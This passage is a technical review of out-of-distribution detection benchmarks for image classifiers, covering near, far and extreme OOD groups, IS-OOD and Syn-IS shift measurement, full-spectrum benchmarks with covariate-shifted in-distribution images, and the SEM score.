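On ViT-B/16, Textures is harder for MSP than either near-OOD set, so a benchmark sorted by this network's MSP scores would put Textures in the near group. On the same network, MDS++, a detector that measures distances between internal features, scores 92.0% on Textures and 70.8% on SSB-hard, so sorting by its scores would keep Textures in the far group. Difficulty depends on the combination of dataset, network and detector, and a fixed grouping can match only some of those combinations.

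### Extreme-OOD

*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl et al.) adds an extreme-OOD group for pictures unrelated in meaning to the known classes. For the food classifiers, these pictures come from the public datasets ImageNet, iNaturalist, Places365 and Textures. The near and far groups differ only in how closely their objects are related to the known foods, but the extreme group also contains ordinary photographs instead of the sorting machine's uniform pictures.

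The next table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over four food tasks and two types of network. If greater distance made detection easier, every detector's score would rise from left to right.

| Detector | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.90 | 85.90 | 81.02 |
| Maximum logit | 78.32 | 85.14 | 69.44 |
| ViM | 85.53 | 93.57 | 97.12 |
| GRAM | 88.13 | 94.03 | 99.99 |

GRAM's scores do rise, and it detects the extreme group almost perfectly. It checks whether features at several depths of the network occur together in the same way as they did in training. All the training pictures have the same blue background, so an ordinary photograph probably produces unusual combinations of features before the network has identified anything in it. The maximum-logit detector, which uses the largest logit without converting it to a probability, does worse on the extreme group than on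 other foods.

For MSP, the order of difficulty depends on the measure. By AUROC, the extreme group is harder than the far group. But at the threshold that accepts 95% of known foods, MSP wrongly accepts 68.8% of near pictures, 60.7% of far ones and 57.2% of extreme ones, so difficulty falls with distance, as expected.

Even GRAM can give surprising results on single classes. With a classifier of almond products and the same 95% setting, it accepted 79.4% of blanched peanuts, which look like almonds, but also 90.6% of wood pellets, a far-OOD class that people can easily tell apart from almonds.

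In the cross-domain tests, Krumpl and colleagues extended the extreme group to other benchmarks and left the official near and far groups unchanged. They warn that a larger semantic shift does not necessarily make detection easier. The most striking case is MSP with the ViT-B/16 network, which has an AUROC of 42.8% on MNIST, so MSP usually scores a random handwritten digit as less anomalous than a random ImageNet photograph. MDS++ detects the digits well with the same network, with an AUROC of 98.0%.

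The extreme group also depends on the training data. MNIST is extreme-OOD for ImageNet-1K but far-OOD for CIFAR-10. The extreme group for CIFAR-10 consists of the ICONIC-444 pictures and microscope images of tissue. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC on the ICONIC-444 pictures is 81.4%, lower than on any near or far set.

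## How the amount of each shift can be measured

Near, far and extreme groups divide a continuous range into two or three parts, and even the boundary between in-distribution and OOD can be hard to place. Long and colleagues compare the problem to the sorites paradox, in which removing grains of sand one at a time eventually leaves no heap, but nobody can say which grain made the difference. Similarly, nobody can say exactly how different an image must be from the training data to count as OOD.

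Class names are not enough to decide whether an image is OOD, since novel classes can overlap with known ones, as "food" does with "corn". Long and colleagues propose measuring how far each image has shifted instead of debating whether it is OOD. Their benchmark, IS-OOD (Incremental Shift OOD), measures semantic and covariate shift separately. Separating the two is difficult. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that both shifts vary in severity and can be entangled in the same data.

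### Separating content from style

IS-OOD relies on CLIP, an OpenAI model with an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained both networks on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers, called features. A photograph of a dog therefore has features close to those of the text "a photo of a dog".

These features mix what a picture shows with how it looks. To separate the two, Long and colleagues developed LAID (Language Aligned Image feature Decomposition). Large image collections rarely have labels for style, but the style named in a sentence is easy to change, so they train LAID on text. Each training step uses three texts, such as:

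- a standard text, "a photo of a dog";
- a text with new content, "a photo of a lamp";
- a text with a new style, "a sketch of a dog".

The content words are ImageNet-21K labels, and the styles come from stock phrases used to classify images with CLIP. If f is a feature with l numbers and W is an l × l matrix, then

f_sem = the first l/2 numbers of f · W

f_cov = the last l/2 numbers of f · W

W is orthogonal, which means that it rotates the features without stretching them, so no information is lost. Training looks for a rotation that puts content in the first half and style in the second, by minimising two quantities:

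L_sem = d_sem(standard, new style) − d_sem(standard, new content) + α

L_cov = d_cov(standard, new content) − d_cov(standard, new style) + α

Here d_sem and d_cov are cosine distances (based on the angle between two features) in the semantic and covariate halves, and α is a fixed margin. Lowering L_sem brings the dog photo and the dog sketch closer together in the semantic half and pushes the lamp photo away. Lowering L_cov brings the dog and lamp photos closer together in the covariate half and pushes the sketch away. A third term, ‖WᵀW − I‖², keeps W close to orthogonal.

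Long and colleagues then apply W to image features. This works only to the extent that CLIP's image and text features align, and they concede that the alignment is imperfect. As a check, they labeled each image with the class whose name had the closest features, using either the whole feature or one half. The table shows the percentage of correct labels.

| Features used | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C (corrupted) | ImageNet-R (renditions) |
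|---|---|---|---|
| Whole CLIP feature | 70.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Semantic half | 67.5 | 43.1 | 66.8 |
| Covariate half | 7.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The semantic half of the feature keeps nearly all the information about class. On ImageNet-R it even performs better than the whole feature, which suggests that it discards some of the style.

The separation is incomplete, however. The covariate half still holds some content, because its accuracy is 7.3%, while guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. The semantic half also responds to appearance, because its accuracy falls by 24 points on ImageNet-C, which has the same classes. Some corrupted images may have lost their content altogether, but the measure probably assigns others a semantic shift that they don't have.

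The equal split may contribute to this, since there is no apparent reason for content and style to need the same number of dimensions. If content needs more than half, the rest of the content ends up in the covariate half. If it needs less, the semantic half has room for style.

Long and colleagues call CLIP a "referee" because they assume it was trained on enough data to judge the test images fairly. But it mislabels 30% of ordinary ImageNet-1K test images, and its results depend on the training texts. IS-OOD treats beaches and snow as content because ImageNet-21K has classes for them, though other datasets may treat them as background. Covariate shift in IS-OOD covers only style, image processing and lighting. Long and colleagues note that other researchers can choose different texts, so researchers still have to decide what counts as content before they measure the shifts.

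### Sorting ImageNet-21K into 64 subsets

The shift of a test image x is its distance from the nearest ID image z, measured separately in each half:

D_sem(x) = min over z of d_sem(x, z)

D_cov(x) = min over z of d_cov(x, z)

In practice, Long and colleagues use the tenth-nearest ID image, because the nearest one may be close only by chance. They sort 11.6 million ImageNet-21K images by their shift from ImageNet-1K, dividing each distance into eight levels to give 64 subsets. The low semantic levels include subspecies of known animals, and the high ones include objects such as gaskets.

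The method can measure the two distances to different ID images, so it can miss new combinations of content and style. Suppose the training data for the cat-or-dog classifier contained photographs of both animals and a few dozen sketches of cats. A sketch of a dog would be close to the dog photographs in content and to the cat sketches in style. Both measured shifts would be small, even though the training data contained no sketches of dogs.

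The largest subset has 840,241 images, the subset with the highest semantic and lowest covariate level has 898, and the subset with the lowest semantic and highest covariate level is empty. Of the 43,793 images at the highest covariate level, 88% are also at the highest semantic level. Long and colleagues conclude that the two shifts are correlated in ImageNet-21K. The maps in ImageNet-OOD make this plausible, but leakage between the two halves would produce the same pattern.

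### How detectors respond to each shift

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. They compared each subset with ordinary ImageNet-1K test images, leaving out subsets that were too small. They then averaged the AUROCs at each level and calculated

sensitivity = | Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(i − (n + 1)/2) / Σ (i − (n + 1)/2)² |

where xᵢ is the AUROC at level i, x̄ is the average over all levels and n is the number of levels. This is the slope of the best-fitting straight line, without its sign. AUROCs of 60, 66 and 72 at three levels give a sensitivity of 6 points per level. A separate correlation coefficient records whether the line rises or falls and how closely the values follow it.

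The table gives both sensitivities on ImageNet-21K. The last two columns give the correlation between AUROC and covariate level on ImageNet-21K and on Syn-IS, a set of generated images described below.

| Detector | Semantic sensitivity | Covariate sensitivity | Covariate correlation, ImageNet-21K | Covariate correlation, Syn-IS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 6.64 | 2.18 | −0.93 | 0.92 |
| MSP | 5.59 | 1.95 | −0.96 | 0.36 |
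| ASH | 5.56 | 1.73 | −0.89 | 0.92 |
| ODIN | 5.26 | 0.46 | −0.63 | 0.92 |
| DICE | 4.52 | 1.29 | −0.88 | −0.41 |
| MDS | 3.50 | 1.98 | −0.91 | 0.99 |
| GradNorm | 1.27 | 0.56 | −0.49 | −0.85 |
| RankFeat | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.51 | −0.94 |

For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40 points from the smallest semantic shift to the largest. It hardly changed for RankFeat or for GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients. Long and colleagues suspect that these two rely on low-level features that CLIP doesn't extract. If so, some changes that affect a detector don't show up in IS-OOD's levels.

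Covariate shift mostly made novel images harder to detect. Long and colleagues describe the effect as small, but KNN's sensitivity of 2.18 points per level adds up to about 15 points over the seven steps from level 1 to level 8. The true effect may be larger if the averages skip the missing subsets, because the highest covariate levels would then consist mainly of images with large semantic shifts, which are easier to detect.

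Long and colleagues want a detector to have high semantic sensitivity and low covariate sensitivity. KNN has the highest semantic sensitivity, but also the highest covariate sensitivity. ODIN's semantic sensitivity is 1.4 points lower than KNN's, but its covariate sensitivity is only about a fifth of KNN's. KNN may also have an advantage because it scores an image by its distance from the nearest training images, as IS-OOD does, although KNN uses the ResNet-50's features instead of CLIP's.

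The table can't show which shift matters more, because semantic and covariate levels are different units. If Long and colleagues had divided the same covariate range into four levels instead of eight, each step would have been twice as large and the covariate sensitivities would have roughly doubled.

This may help explain a disagreement between papers. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work for the view that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Its own benchmark, ImageNet-X, takes known and novel classes from the same dataset to keep covariate shift small. For example, dalmatians are a known class and Great Pyrenees dogs are a novel one. A modest change of style could easily outweigh the difference between two dog breeds. ImageNet-21K has a much wider range of content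 and, according to Long and colleagues, few drastic changes of style.

IS-OOD also only partly avoids the sorites problem. It treats every image in a subset as OOD when computing AUROC, so contamination can still lower the scores at the lowest semantic levels. MSP's average AUROC was 68.0% on all of ImageNet-21K and 79.5% on the subsets with larger semantic shifts. Long and colleagues attribute the higher score to fewer labelling problems, but it could also be higher because larger shifts are easier to detect.

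### Generated images with extreme styles

To test more drastic changes of style, Long and colleagues made Syn-IS (Synthetic Incremental Shift) with SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. They combined ImageNet-21K labels with 51 style templates, including HDR photography, stained glass and papercut, and generated 5,000 images for each of the 64 subsets. In ImageNet-21K, the correlation between semantic and covariate shift leaves gaps in the data, which Syn-IS avoids by making all subsets the same size.

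On Syn-IS, five of the eight detectors did better as covariate shift increased, but on ImageNet-21K seven of them did worse. Long and colleagues suggest that a moderate change of style makes it harder for the network to extract an object's content, so a novel object becomes less distinctive. They suggest that an extreme style such as papercut is itself unfamiliar, so the detector flags the image because of its style.

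However, the two datasets use different scales, so comparing them can't show where the effect reverses. ImageNet-21K's levels are distances between images, while Syn-IS's are distances between a prompt's text and ImageNet-1K's images. Long and colleagues calculated the Syn-IS distances before generating any images, so an image keeps the level of the style requested even if the generator ignores part of the prompt.

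Generated images can also contain patterns that real photographs lack. Most detectors did better on Syn-IS than on ImageNet-21K at low semantic levels, and Long and colleagues think the detectors were picking up these patterns. This left less room for improvement at higher levels, and KNN's semantic sensitivity fell from 6.64 to 3.30. The BROAD benchmark, which *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses to test detectors, treats generated images as a form of covariate shift. By that standard, every Syn-IS image, even at level 1, has a covariate shift that prompt-based distances can't measure. Comparing generated novel classes with generated known classes, instead of with real photographs, would largely remove this problem.

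GradNorm did much worse on Syn-IS, possibly because of the number of objects in each image. Each Syn-IS prompt names one object, so the images probably contain fewer objects than many ImageNet-21K photographs do. GradNorm tends to flag images whose softmax probabilities are spread evenly over the classes, and the network may spread them less evenly when an image contains fewer objects. Long and colleagues did not set out to vary the number of objects.

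### Word similarity and corruption severity

Tian and colleagues built graded test sets in 2021 without using CLIP. For covariate shift, they used the five severity levels of CIFAR-10-C. For semantic shift, they sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten groups by their similarity to CIFAR-10's classes.

Researchers used GloVe to measure how similar CIFAR-100 classes are to CIFAR-10 classes. GloVe represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words it appears with, in this case in Wikipedia and news articles. To compare two class names, they multiplied the lists number by number and added the products to get their similarity. They then scored each CIFAR-100 class by its highest similarity to any CIFAR-10 class.

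| Group | Average similarity | Some of its classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest) | 24.96 | pickup truck, bus, cattle, trout |
| 2 | 21.99 | leopard, rabbit, orchid |
| 7 | 12.65 | fox, lobster, bed |
| 8 | 10.18 | streetcar, bottle, goldfish |
| 10 (farthest) | 7.50 | sunflower, lamp, lawnmower |

The extremes look reasonable, but orchids count as closer to CIFAR-10 than foxes or streetcars do, even though a fox looks a lot like a dog and an orchid resembles nothing in CIFAR-10. GloVe is trained only on text, and some class names have other meanings. "Fox", for example, is also a surname and a broadcaster, which may affect its word vector when the training text includes news articles.

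Word similarity separated the closest group from the farthest but did little to order the groups in between. With an ordinary network and the gap between the largest and average logits as the score, AUROC rose from 84.0% on the closest group to 92.3% on the farthest. From the second group to the eighth, it stayed between 87.5% and 89.2% with no consistent trend.

Corruption severity had a clearer effect. AUROC rose from 60.7% to 78.7% over the five levels of motion blur, and from 65.1% to 89.0% for shot noise. Tian and colleagues count these images as OOD, although they show known classes. In IS-OOD, the covariate levels apply to images of classes from a different dataset, and most detectors did worse as the level rose. The two results are compatible if a change in appearance hides the features that identify an object, which would make a known object look less familiar and a new one less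 distinctive.

Tian and colleagues also tried to measure the two shifts separately inside the classifier. A logit depends on the length of the image's feature vector f, the length of the class's weight vector wᵢ and the angle φᵢ between them. The gap between the largest and the average logit therefore splits into two factors:

max lⱼ − average lᵢ = ‖f‖ × (max ‖wⱼ‖ cos φⱼ − average ‖wᵢ‖ cos φᵢ)

Tian and colleagues use the first factor to score covariate shift and the second to score semantic shift. On an ordinary network, however, the semantic score responded more strongly to motion blur. Its AUROC rose from 61.0% to 81.4%, while the covariate score's AUROC rose from 58.7% to 72.7%. After they changed the network to make the lengths and angles more sensitive, the covariate score did better, with its AUROC rising from 67.0% to 91.3%, but the semantic score's AUROC still rose from 59.1% to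 82.2%. They acknowledge that the two shifts nearly always occur together in images, because noise also makes an image's class less clear.

### Telling kinds of shift apart

A single distance can't distinguish between images that have shifted by the same amount in different ways. For example, a stained-glass dog and a papercut dog might be equally far from the training photographs.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves that this problem affects any detector with a single score. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.4 to each of a thousand dog sketches and a thousand fox photographs. The two sets have identical lists of scores, so no rule based on the score alone can tell them apart. More generally, when different images share a score, the mix of those images can change without changing how often the score occurs. The same reasoning applies to IS-OOD's pair of distances, although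 two images are less likely to match on both.

The paper's alternative, DISC (Diffusion-based Statistical Characterization), describes each image with many numbers. It uses a diffusion model, which is a network trained to remove noise from ID images, and works in four steps:

1. Add noise to the image at several strengths.
2. Have the diffusion model remove the noise at each strength.
3. Compare each noisy image with its cleaned version, using measures of pixel error, structure, perceived similarity, texture and frequency, among others.
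4. Give all the results to a clustering algorithm, or to a small network trained to name the kind of shift.

With M measures and N noise strengths, each image gets M × N numbers. The CIFAR-10 test used five groups of shifted data: images altered slightly to fool a classifier, mirrored images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies, and handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the groups were ImageNet-A (photographs that classifiers often misclassify), ImageNet-O, ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10, and MNIST. The table shows how often the small network predicted the right group.

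| Input to the small network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP score | 37.6% | 20.2% |
| All the standard detectors' scores together | 70.8% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 71.3% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, DISC leads the combined scores by half a point, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the improvement over MSP there seems to come from using many numbers, whether or not they come from a diffusion model. On ImageNet, DISC leads by 28 points.

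Some of that accuracy may come from recognising datasets instead of shifts, since MNIST and CIFAR-10 also differ from ImageNet in appearance. DISC also doesn't measure how large a shift is, and the small network can only assign inputs to groups it saw in training. If it were trained on the five CIFAR-10 groups and then given a foggy photograph of a truck, none of its possible outputs would be correct.

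## How full-spectrum benchmarks combine the splits

A detector that flags every drawing as out-of-distribution isn't penalised in standard detection, because the test includes no drawings of known classes. It is penalised in full-spectrum detection, which counts covariate-shifted ID (csID) images, such as the dog sketch, as in-distribution. Yang and colleagues introduced full-spectrum detection in 2022 with three benchmarks, DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID. Zhang and colleagues added two ImageNet versions in OpenOOD v1.5.

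### What each benchmark contains

| Benchmark | ID | csID | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | MNIST | USPS, SVHN | notMNIST, FashionMNIST | Textures, CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet, Places365 |
| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, FashionMNIST, Textures, CIFAR-100-C |
| COVID | Chest X-rays from the Valencian region | Chest X-rays from ActualMed and Hannover | Bone X-rays, COVID-19 CT scans | MNIST, CIFAR-10, Textures, Tiny ImageNet |
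| ImageNet-200 | Photographs of 200 ImageNet classes | All of ImageNet-R, and the same 200 classes from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | 45,000 ImageNet validation photographs | 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, all of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-V2 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

In DIGITS, the csID images outnumber the ordinary ID test images. The ID test set has 10,000 handwritten digits, while the csID group has 9,298 digits from the USPS dataset and 26,032 photographed house numbers from SVHN. SVHN is csID here because its images show digits, which are the known classes, but it is far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has no digit classes.

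For OBJECTS, Yang and colleagues matched five classes from the full ImageNet collection to each CIFAR-10 class and took 200 test images from each ImageNet class, 10,000 in total. They called the result ImageNet-10, a name other researchers use for a different dataset that they pair with ImageNet-20. The dogs in Yang and colleagues' set include golden retrievers, which are also a class in Tiny ImageNet, one of the near-OOD sets. Unless someone removes the overlap, as Zhang and colleagues did in their CIFAR benchmarks, a detector has to accept golden retrievers from ImageNet-10 and flag those from Tiny ImageNet.

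The COVID benchmark imitates a change that a medical classifier could face in practice. The classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 from 2,443 positive and 2,501 negative chest X-rays, all from one regional image bank in Spain. The csID images are X-rays from two other sources, 132 from ActualMed and 243 from Hannover Medical School. The disease is the same in all the sources, but the images can look different because other hospitals use other machines. A system that flagged every X-ray from a new hospital would be of little use there, even if it was also good at flagging pictures of bones.

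All 375 of these X-rays are positive, so the proportion of positive cases changes along with the hospital. If the network tends to give positive cases lower confidence, even in X-rays from its training source, some of the apparent effect of changing hospitals is due to label shift.

For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues drew their 10,000 ImageNet-C images evenly from the 75 combinations of corruption and severity. They kept the standard benchmark's OOD sets, so any difference between a detector's standard and full-spectrum scores comes from the added csID images. Those images are spread unevenly over the classes. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, with 150 images per class on average, so each of these classes counts for much more in the full-spectrum test than each of the other 800.

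OpenMIBOOD, the medical benchmark from 2025, has three tasks: microscope images of tissue (MIDOG), endoscopic video (PhaKIR) and brain MRI (OASIS-3). Krumpl and colleagues mention scanner differences as one reason medical models fail. In their 2026 tests, MSP's AUROC averaged 57.8% over the three tasks and was 40.0% on endoscopic video. Their own detector, PRISM, which models features from shallow and deep layers together, averaged 94.9%. These averages cover groups of novel data, so they don't measure how a detector handles familiar tissue from an unfamiliar scanner.

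### What goes into the pooled score

A full-spectrum benchmark still reports one AUROC for each OOD group. It is the probability that a random OOD image gets a higher OOD score than a random image from the pool of ID and csID images. Let w be the share of ordinary ID images in the pool. A random image from the pool is an ordinary one with probability w and a csID one with probability 1 − w, so

pooled AUROC = w × AUROC(ID against OOD) + (1 − w) × AUROC(csID against OOD)

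The formula also holds for an average over several OOD datasets, provided that each one faces the same pool.

Zhang and colleagues report that MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K falls from 76.02% in the standard test to 60.79% in the full-spectrum test. With the formula, we can work out how MSP did on the csID images alone. The pool has 45,000 ordinary photographs. The csID group has 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2, which makes w equal to 45,000/95,000, or 47.4%. Then

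60.79 = 0.474 × 76.02 + 0.526 × AUROC(csID against near-OOD)

and the missing AUROC is about 47%, slightly below chance.

This estimate depends on the size of ImageNet-V2. Zhang and colleagues say they used the full dataset but don't report how many images it contained, and Recht and colleagues released three versions with 10,000 images each. If the pool contained all three, the AUROC would be about 51%. In either case, MSP barely separates csID images from new classes. It still separates ordinary photographs from new classes as well as before, since adding csID images doesn't change the score of any other image.

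The 47% is also an average over three quite different datasets. ImageNet-V2 contains ordinary photographs, so MSP probably distinguishes them from images of new classes fairly well. If MSP's AUROC were 70% on ImageNet-V2, it would have to average about 41% on the corrupted images and renditions.

Direct measurements give similar values. Yang and colleagues compared csID images with the novel classes in their ImageNet-OOD dataset. Averaged over 13 convolutional networks, MSP's AUROC was 55.5% with ImageNet-C as the in-distribution data, 48.0% with ImageNet-R and 46.4% with ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 79.8% with ordinary ImageNet photographs.

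### Results on ImageNet-1K

Most of the detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2023 lost more than 10 points on near-OOD data in the full-spectrum setting. The table shows four of these detectors. The values in the last column are calculated with the formula, assuming 50,000 csID images.

| Detector | Standard, near-OOD | Full-spectrum, near-OOD | csID against near-OOD (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
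| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 | 47.1 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 | 49.9 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 | 53.5 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 | 60.2 |

The four detectors rank in the opposite order on the full-spectrum test. MOS ranks last on the standard test, but its performance drops the least of all the methods compared. Its network uses a two-level hierarchy that places the 1,000 classes in broad groups. This may help with csID images, because a sketch of a terrier can be hard to assign to a breed but easy to recognise as a dog. Zhang and colleagues don't test that explanation.

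Far-OOD scores also fall, from 85.23% to 72.32% for MSP, from 90.92% to 83.04% for SHE and from 90.25% to 83.49% for GradNorm. By the formula, GradNorm's AUROC for csID against far-OOD is still about 77%, so a detector that fails to separate sketches from unfamiliar tools may still separate both from pictures of plants or textures.

Changing how the classifier is trained helped more than switching between detectors. AugMix, which trains a classifier on altered copies of its training images, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD score from 61.21% to 69.66%, the best in the 2023 comparison. It raised MSP's score only to 63.14%, and it did not improve SHE's score on far-OOD data. AugMix also improved the classifier's accuracy on the pooled ID and csID images from 54.35% to 57.46%. It is one of several methods developed to make classifiers more robust to covariate shift, and Zhang and colleagues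 suggest that others might improve detection as well.

### How the mix changes the score

The share of csID images, about half, follows from the sizes of datasets that other researchers had published for other purposes, not from any principle. The next table shows the results of applying the formula to MSP and MOS on ImageNet-1K with different mixes.

| Ordinary photographs in the pool | MSP, near-OOD | MOS, near-OOD |
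|---|---|---|
| 100% (standard detection) | 76.0 | 72.9 |
| 90% | 73.1 | 71.6 |
| 75% | 68.8 | 69.7 |
| 47% (OpenOOD v1.5) | 60.8 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 61.4 |

MSP is the better detector when more than about 80% of the known-class images are ordinary photographs. Below that share, MOS is better. MSP is therefore the better choice for an engineer whose cameras damage one picture in twenty, even though MOS's published full-spectrum score is more than five points higher.

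Ordinary photographs make up only about a fifth of the pool in the ImageNet-200 version, a much smaller share than in the ImageNet-1K version. ImageNet supplies 50 validation photographs per class, or at most 10,000 for 200 classes, but the benchmark still includes all 30,000 images from ImageNet-R, plus roughly 2,000 each from ImageNet-C and ImageNet-V2. MSP's near-OOD AUROC is higher on ImageNet-200 than on ImageNet-1K in the standard test, at 83.34%, but the different mix makes it lower in the full-spectrum test, at 54.35%. Its AUROC for csID against near-OOD comes to about 47%, nearly the same as on ImageNet-1K. With ImageNet-1K's mix, MSP's full-spectrum AUROC on ImageNet-200 would be about 64%.

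Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) report newer results for ImageNet-200 in *Diffusion-based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They train a classifier on artificial novel images made from its own training photographs. Their method, SONA, adds noise to a photograph and uses a diffusion model to remove it, steering the model to replace the original class with another while keeping the parts of the picture that have little to do with the original class. For instance, a barn can turn into an airliner with some of its surroundings left in place. The classifier learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the known classes for such pictures.

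The table compares SONA with MSP and with two other methods that train on extra images. Outlier Exposure uses real photographs of other classes, and DreamOOD generates images from text prompts without starting from a training photograph.

| Detector | Near-OOD, standard | Near-OOD, full-spectrum | Far-OOD, standard | Far-OOD, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.34 | 54.35 | 90.13 | 66.11 |
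| Outlier Exposure | 84.84 | 56.58 | 89.02 | 60.80 |
| DreamOOD | 80.62 | 51.27 | 92.29 | 65.91 |
| SONA | 88.38 | 58.22 | 95.87 | 70.69 |

SONA has the highest average in every column and also leads the five other methods in the full-spectrum comparison. But 58.22% is a low score for the best of nine methods. Ordinary photographs make up a fifth of the pool, so this score implies an AUROC of about 50% for csID against near-OOD, the same as guessing. The generated images probably explain both results. They pair a familiar style with a new class, which trains the network to detect a change of content. None of them pairs a known class with a new style, so the network isn't trained to accept an image such as a painting of a barn.

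The mix affects FPR@95 differently, and the effect depends on which images count as positives. If OOD images are the positives, the threshold depends only on them, and the pooled value is again a weighted average of the values for ID and csID images. In the full-spectrum paper, ID and csID images are the positives, so the threshold must accept 95% of them combined. Once csID images make up more than 5% of that pool, the threshold has to be loose enough to accept enough csID images to reach 95%, and many OOD images pass with them. In DIGITS, where 78% of the pool is csID, including the csID images raised the share of notMNIST letters that MSP wrongly accepted from 43.09% to 99.97%.

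### Why detectors flag unfamiliar styles

One possible explanation for the low scores is that csID images simply differ more from the training data than near-OOD images do. A tattoo of a dog looks very unlike an ImageNet photograph, while many pictures in SSB-hard look just like one. Yang and colleagues, the makers of ImageNet-OOD, designed an experiment to remove this difference:

1. They measured how far each image in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD was from the closest ImageNet-1K image. For this they used the features of a separate network, trained without labels on a different collection of photographs.
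2. They divided each dataset into 100 subsets, so that the images within a subset had similar distances.
3. They calculated detectors' AUROC for each subset against ordinary ImageNet-1K images, using a ResNet-50 classifier.

In this experiment, images from both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD count as OOD, so a higher AUROC for ImageNet-R means that the detector flags known classes in a new style more readily than new classes. AUROC generally rose with distance, but at similar distances Energy (called EBO in OpenOOD v1.5), ViM and ReAct all detected ImageNet-R's renditions better than ImageNet-OOD's new classes. Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset's results and found that, for these three detectors, the 95% confidence intervals of the intercepts did not overlap.

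Distance alone therefore can't explain why the newer detectors flag csID images, if the separate network measures changes of style and content equally well. But that network may understate changes of style, because networks trained this way learn to give altered copies of a picture similar features. Some of ImageNet-R's renditions would then be farther from ImageNet-1K than measured.

A photograph of an ostrich gives a clearer example because only the zoom changes. The classifier labelled the original correctly with nearly 100% confidence. The table shows the share of ImageNet-OOD images that looked more anomalous than the ostrich before and after Yang and colleagues zoomed the picture.

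| Detector | Before the zoom | After the zoom |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | over 99% | 95.3% |
| Energy | over 99% | 83.7% |
| ViM | over 99% | 61.6% |
| ReAct | over 99% | 61.4% |

After the zoom, the classifier still labeled the ostrich correctly with 98% confidence, but ViM and ReAct scored nearly four in ten pictures of new classes as less anomalous than the ostrich. One picture doesn't show how often this happens, but results for whole datasets are consistent with it. With ImageNet-R as the in-distribution data and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD data, AUROC was 38.9% for Energy, 35.9% for ViM and 35.0% for ReAct, all well below MSP's 48.0%.

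Some of a detector's response to an image's appearance exists before the network is trained. Yang and colleagues ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any class, so every detector should score close to 50%. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to flag severely blurred images and accept severely noisy ones. They also tended to accept ImageNet-R's renditions, which detectors on trained networks tend to flag. The bias against renditions must therefore come from training, though some of the bias against blur may come from the network's structure.

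Long and colleagues' IS-OOD results seem to conflict with this, possibly because ImageNet-21K varies much more in content than in style. Suppose a detector's score rises by 1 point for each unit of change in content and by 2 points for each unit of change in style. In a collection where content varies by 10 units and style by 2, content changes the score by up to 10 points and style by up to 4, so the detector looks more sensitive to content. But the score rises by 10 points for a painting of a known class that is 5 units away in style, and by only 5 points for a photograph of a new class that is 5 units away in content. In that test, the same detector looks more sensitive to style. Real detectors may not respond this regularly, as the tests on Syn-IS showed.

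### The SEM score

If style causes the errors, a detector could try to measure it and subtract it. The full-spectrum paper by Yang and colleagues proposes a score of this kind, called SEM. It treats an image's features x as a combination of semantic features xₛ (content) and non-semantic features xₙ (style) and assumes that the two are independent:

p(x) = p(xₛ) × p(xₙ)

Dividing by p(xₙ) and taking logarithms leaves only the content:

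SEM(x) = log p(xₛ) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here a high score means in-distribution. The two terms come from different parts of the network:

- For p(xₙ), Yang and colleagues use the first convolutional layer, which turns an image into a set of maps, one for each pattern it responds to. They take the mean and the standard deviation of each map. These numbers reflect things like contrast and colour but not where anything is in the picture.
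- For p(x), they use the features from the end of the network, which contain both content and style.

In each case they fit a mixture of bell curves to the ID training images, which gives a probability density for any new image. They also fine-tune the network so that the style statistics of ID images cluster more tightly and move away from those of artificially altered images.

Here is how the subtraction would work for three of the images from the cat-or-dog example, with invented values:

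| Image | log p(x) | log p(xₙ) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Pencil sketch of a dog | −18 | −12 | −6 |
| Photograph of a fox | −15 | −4 | −11 |

The sketch is more anomalous than the fox when scored by log p(x) alone. After the subtraction, the sketch is as normal as the dog photograph, and only the fox is anomalous.

In the 2022 tests, SEM did far better than MSP on two of the three near-OOD groups:

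| Benchmark | MSP, near-OOD | SEM, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | SEM, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | 36.12 | 88.47 | 54.93 | 69.73 |
| OBJECTS | 71.55 | 75.73 | 72.27 | 78.42 |
| COVID | 21.70 | 97.24 | 29.73 | 81.72 |

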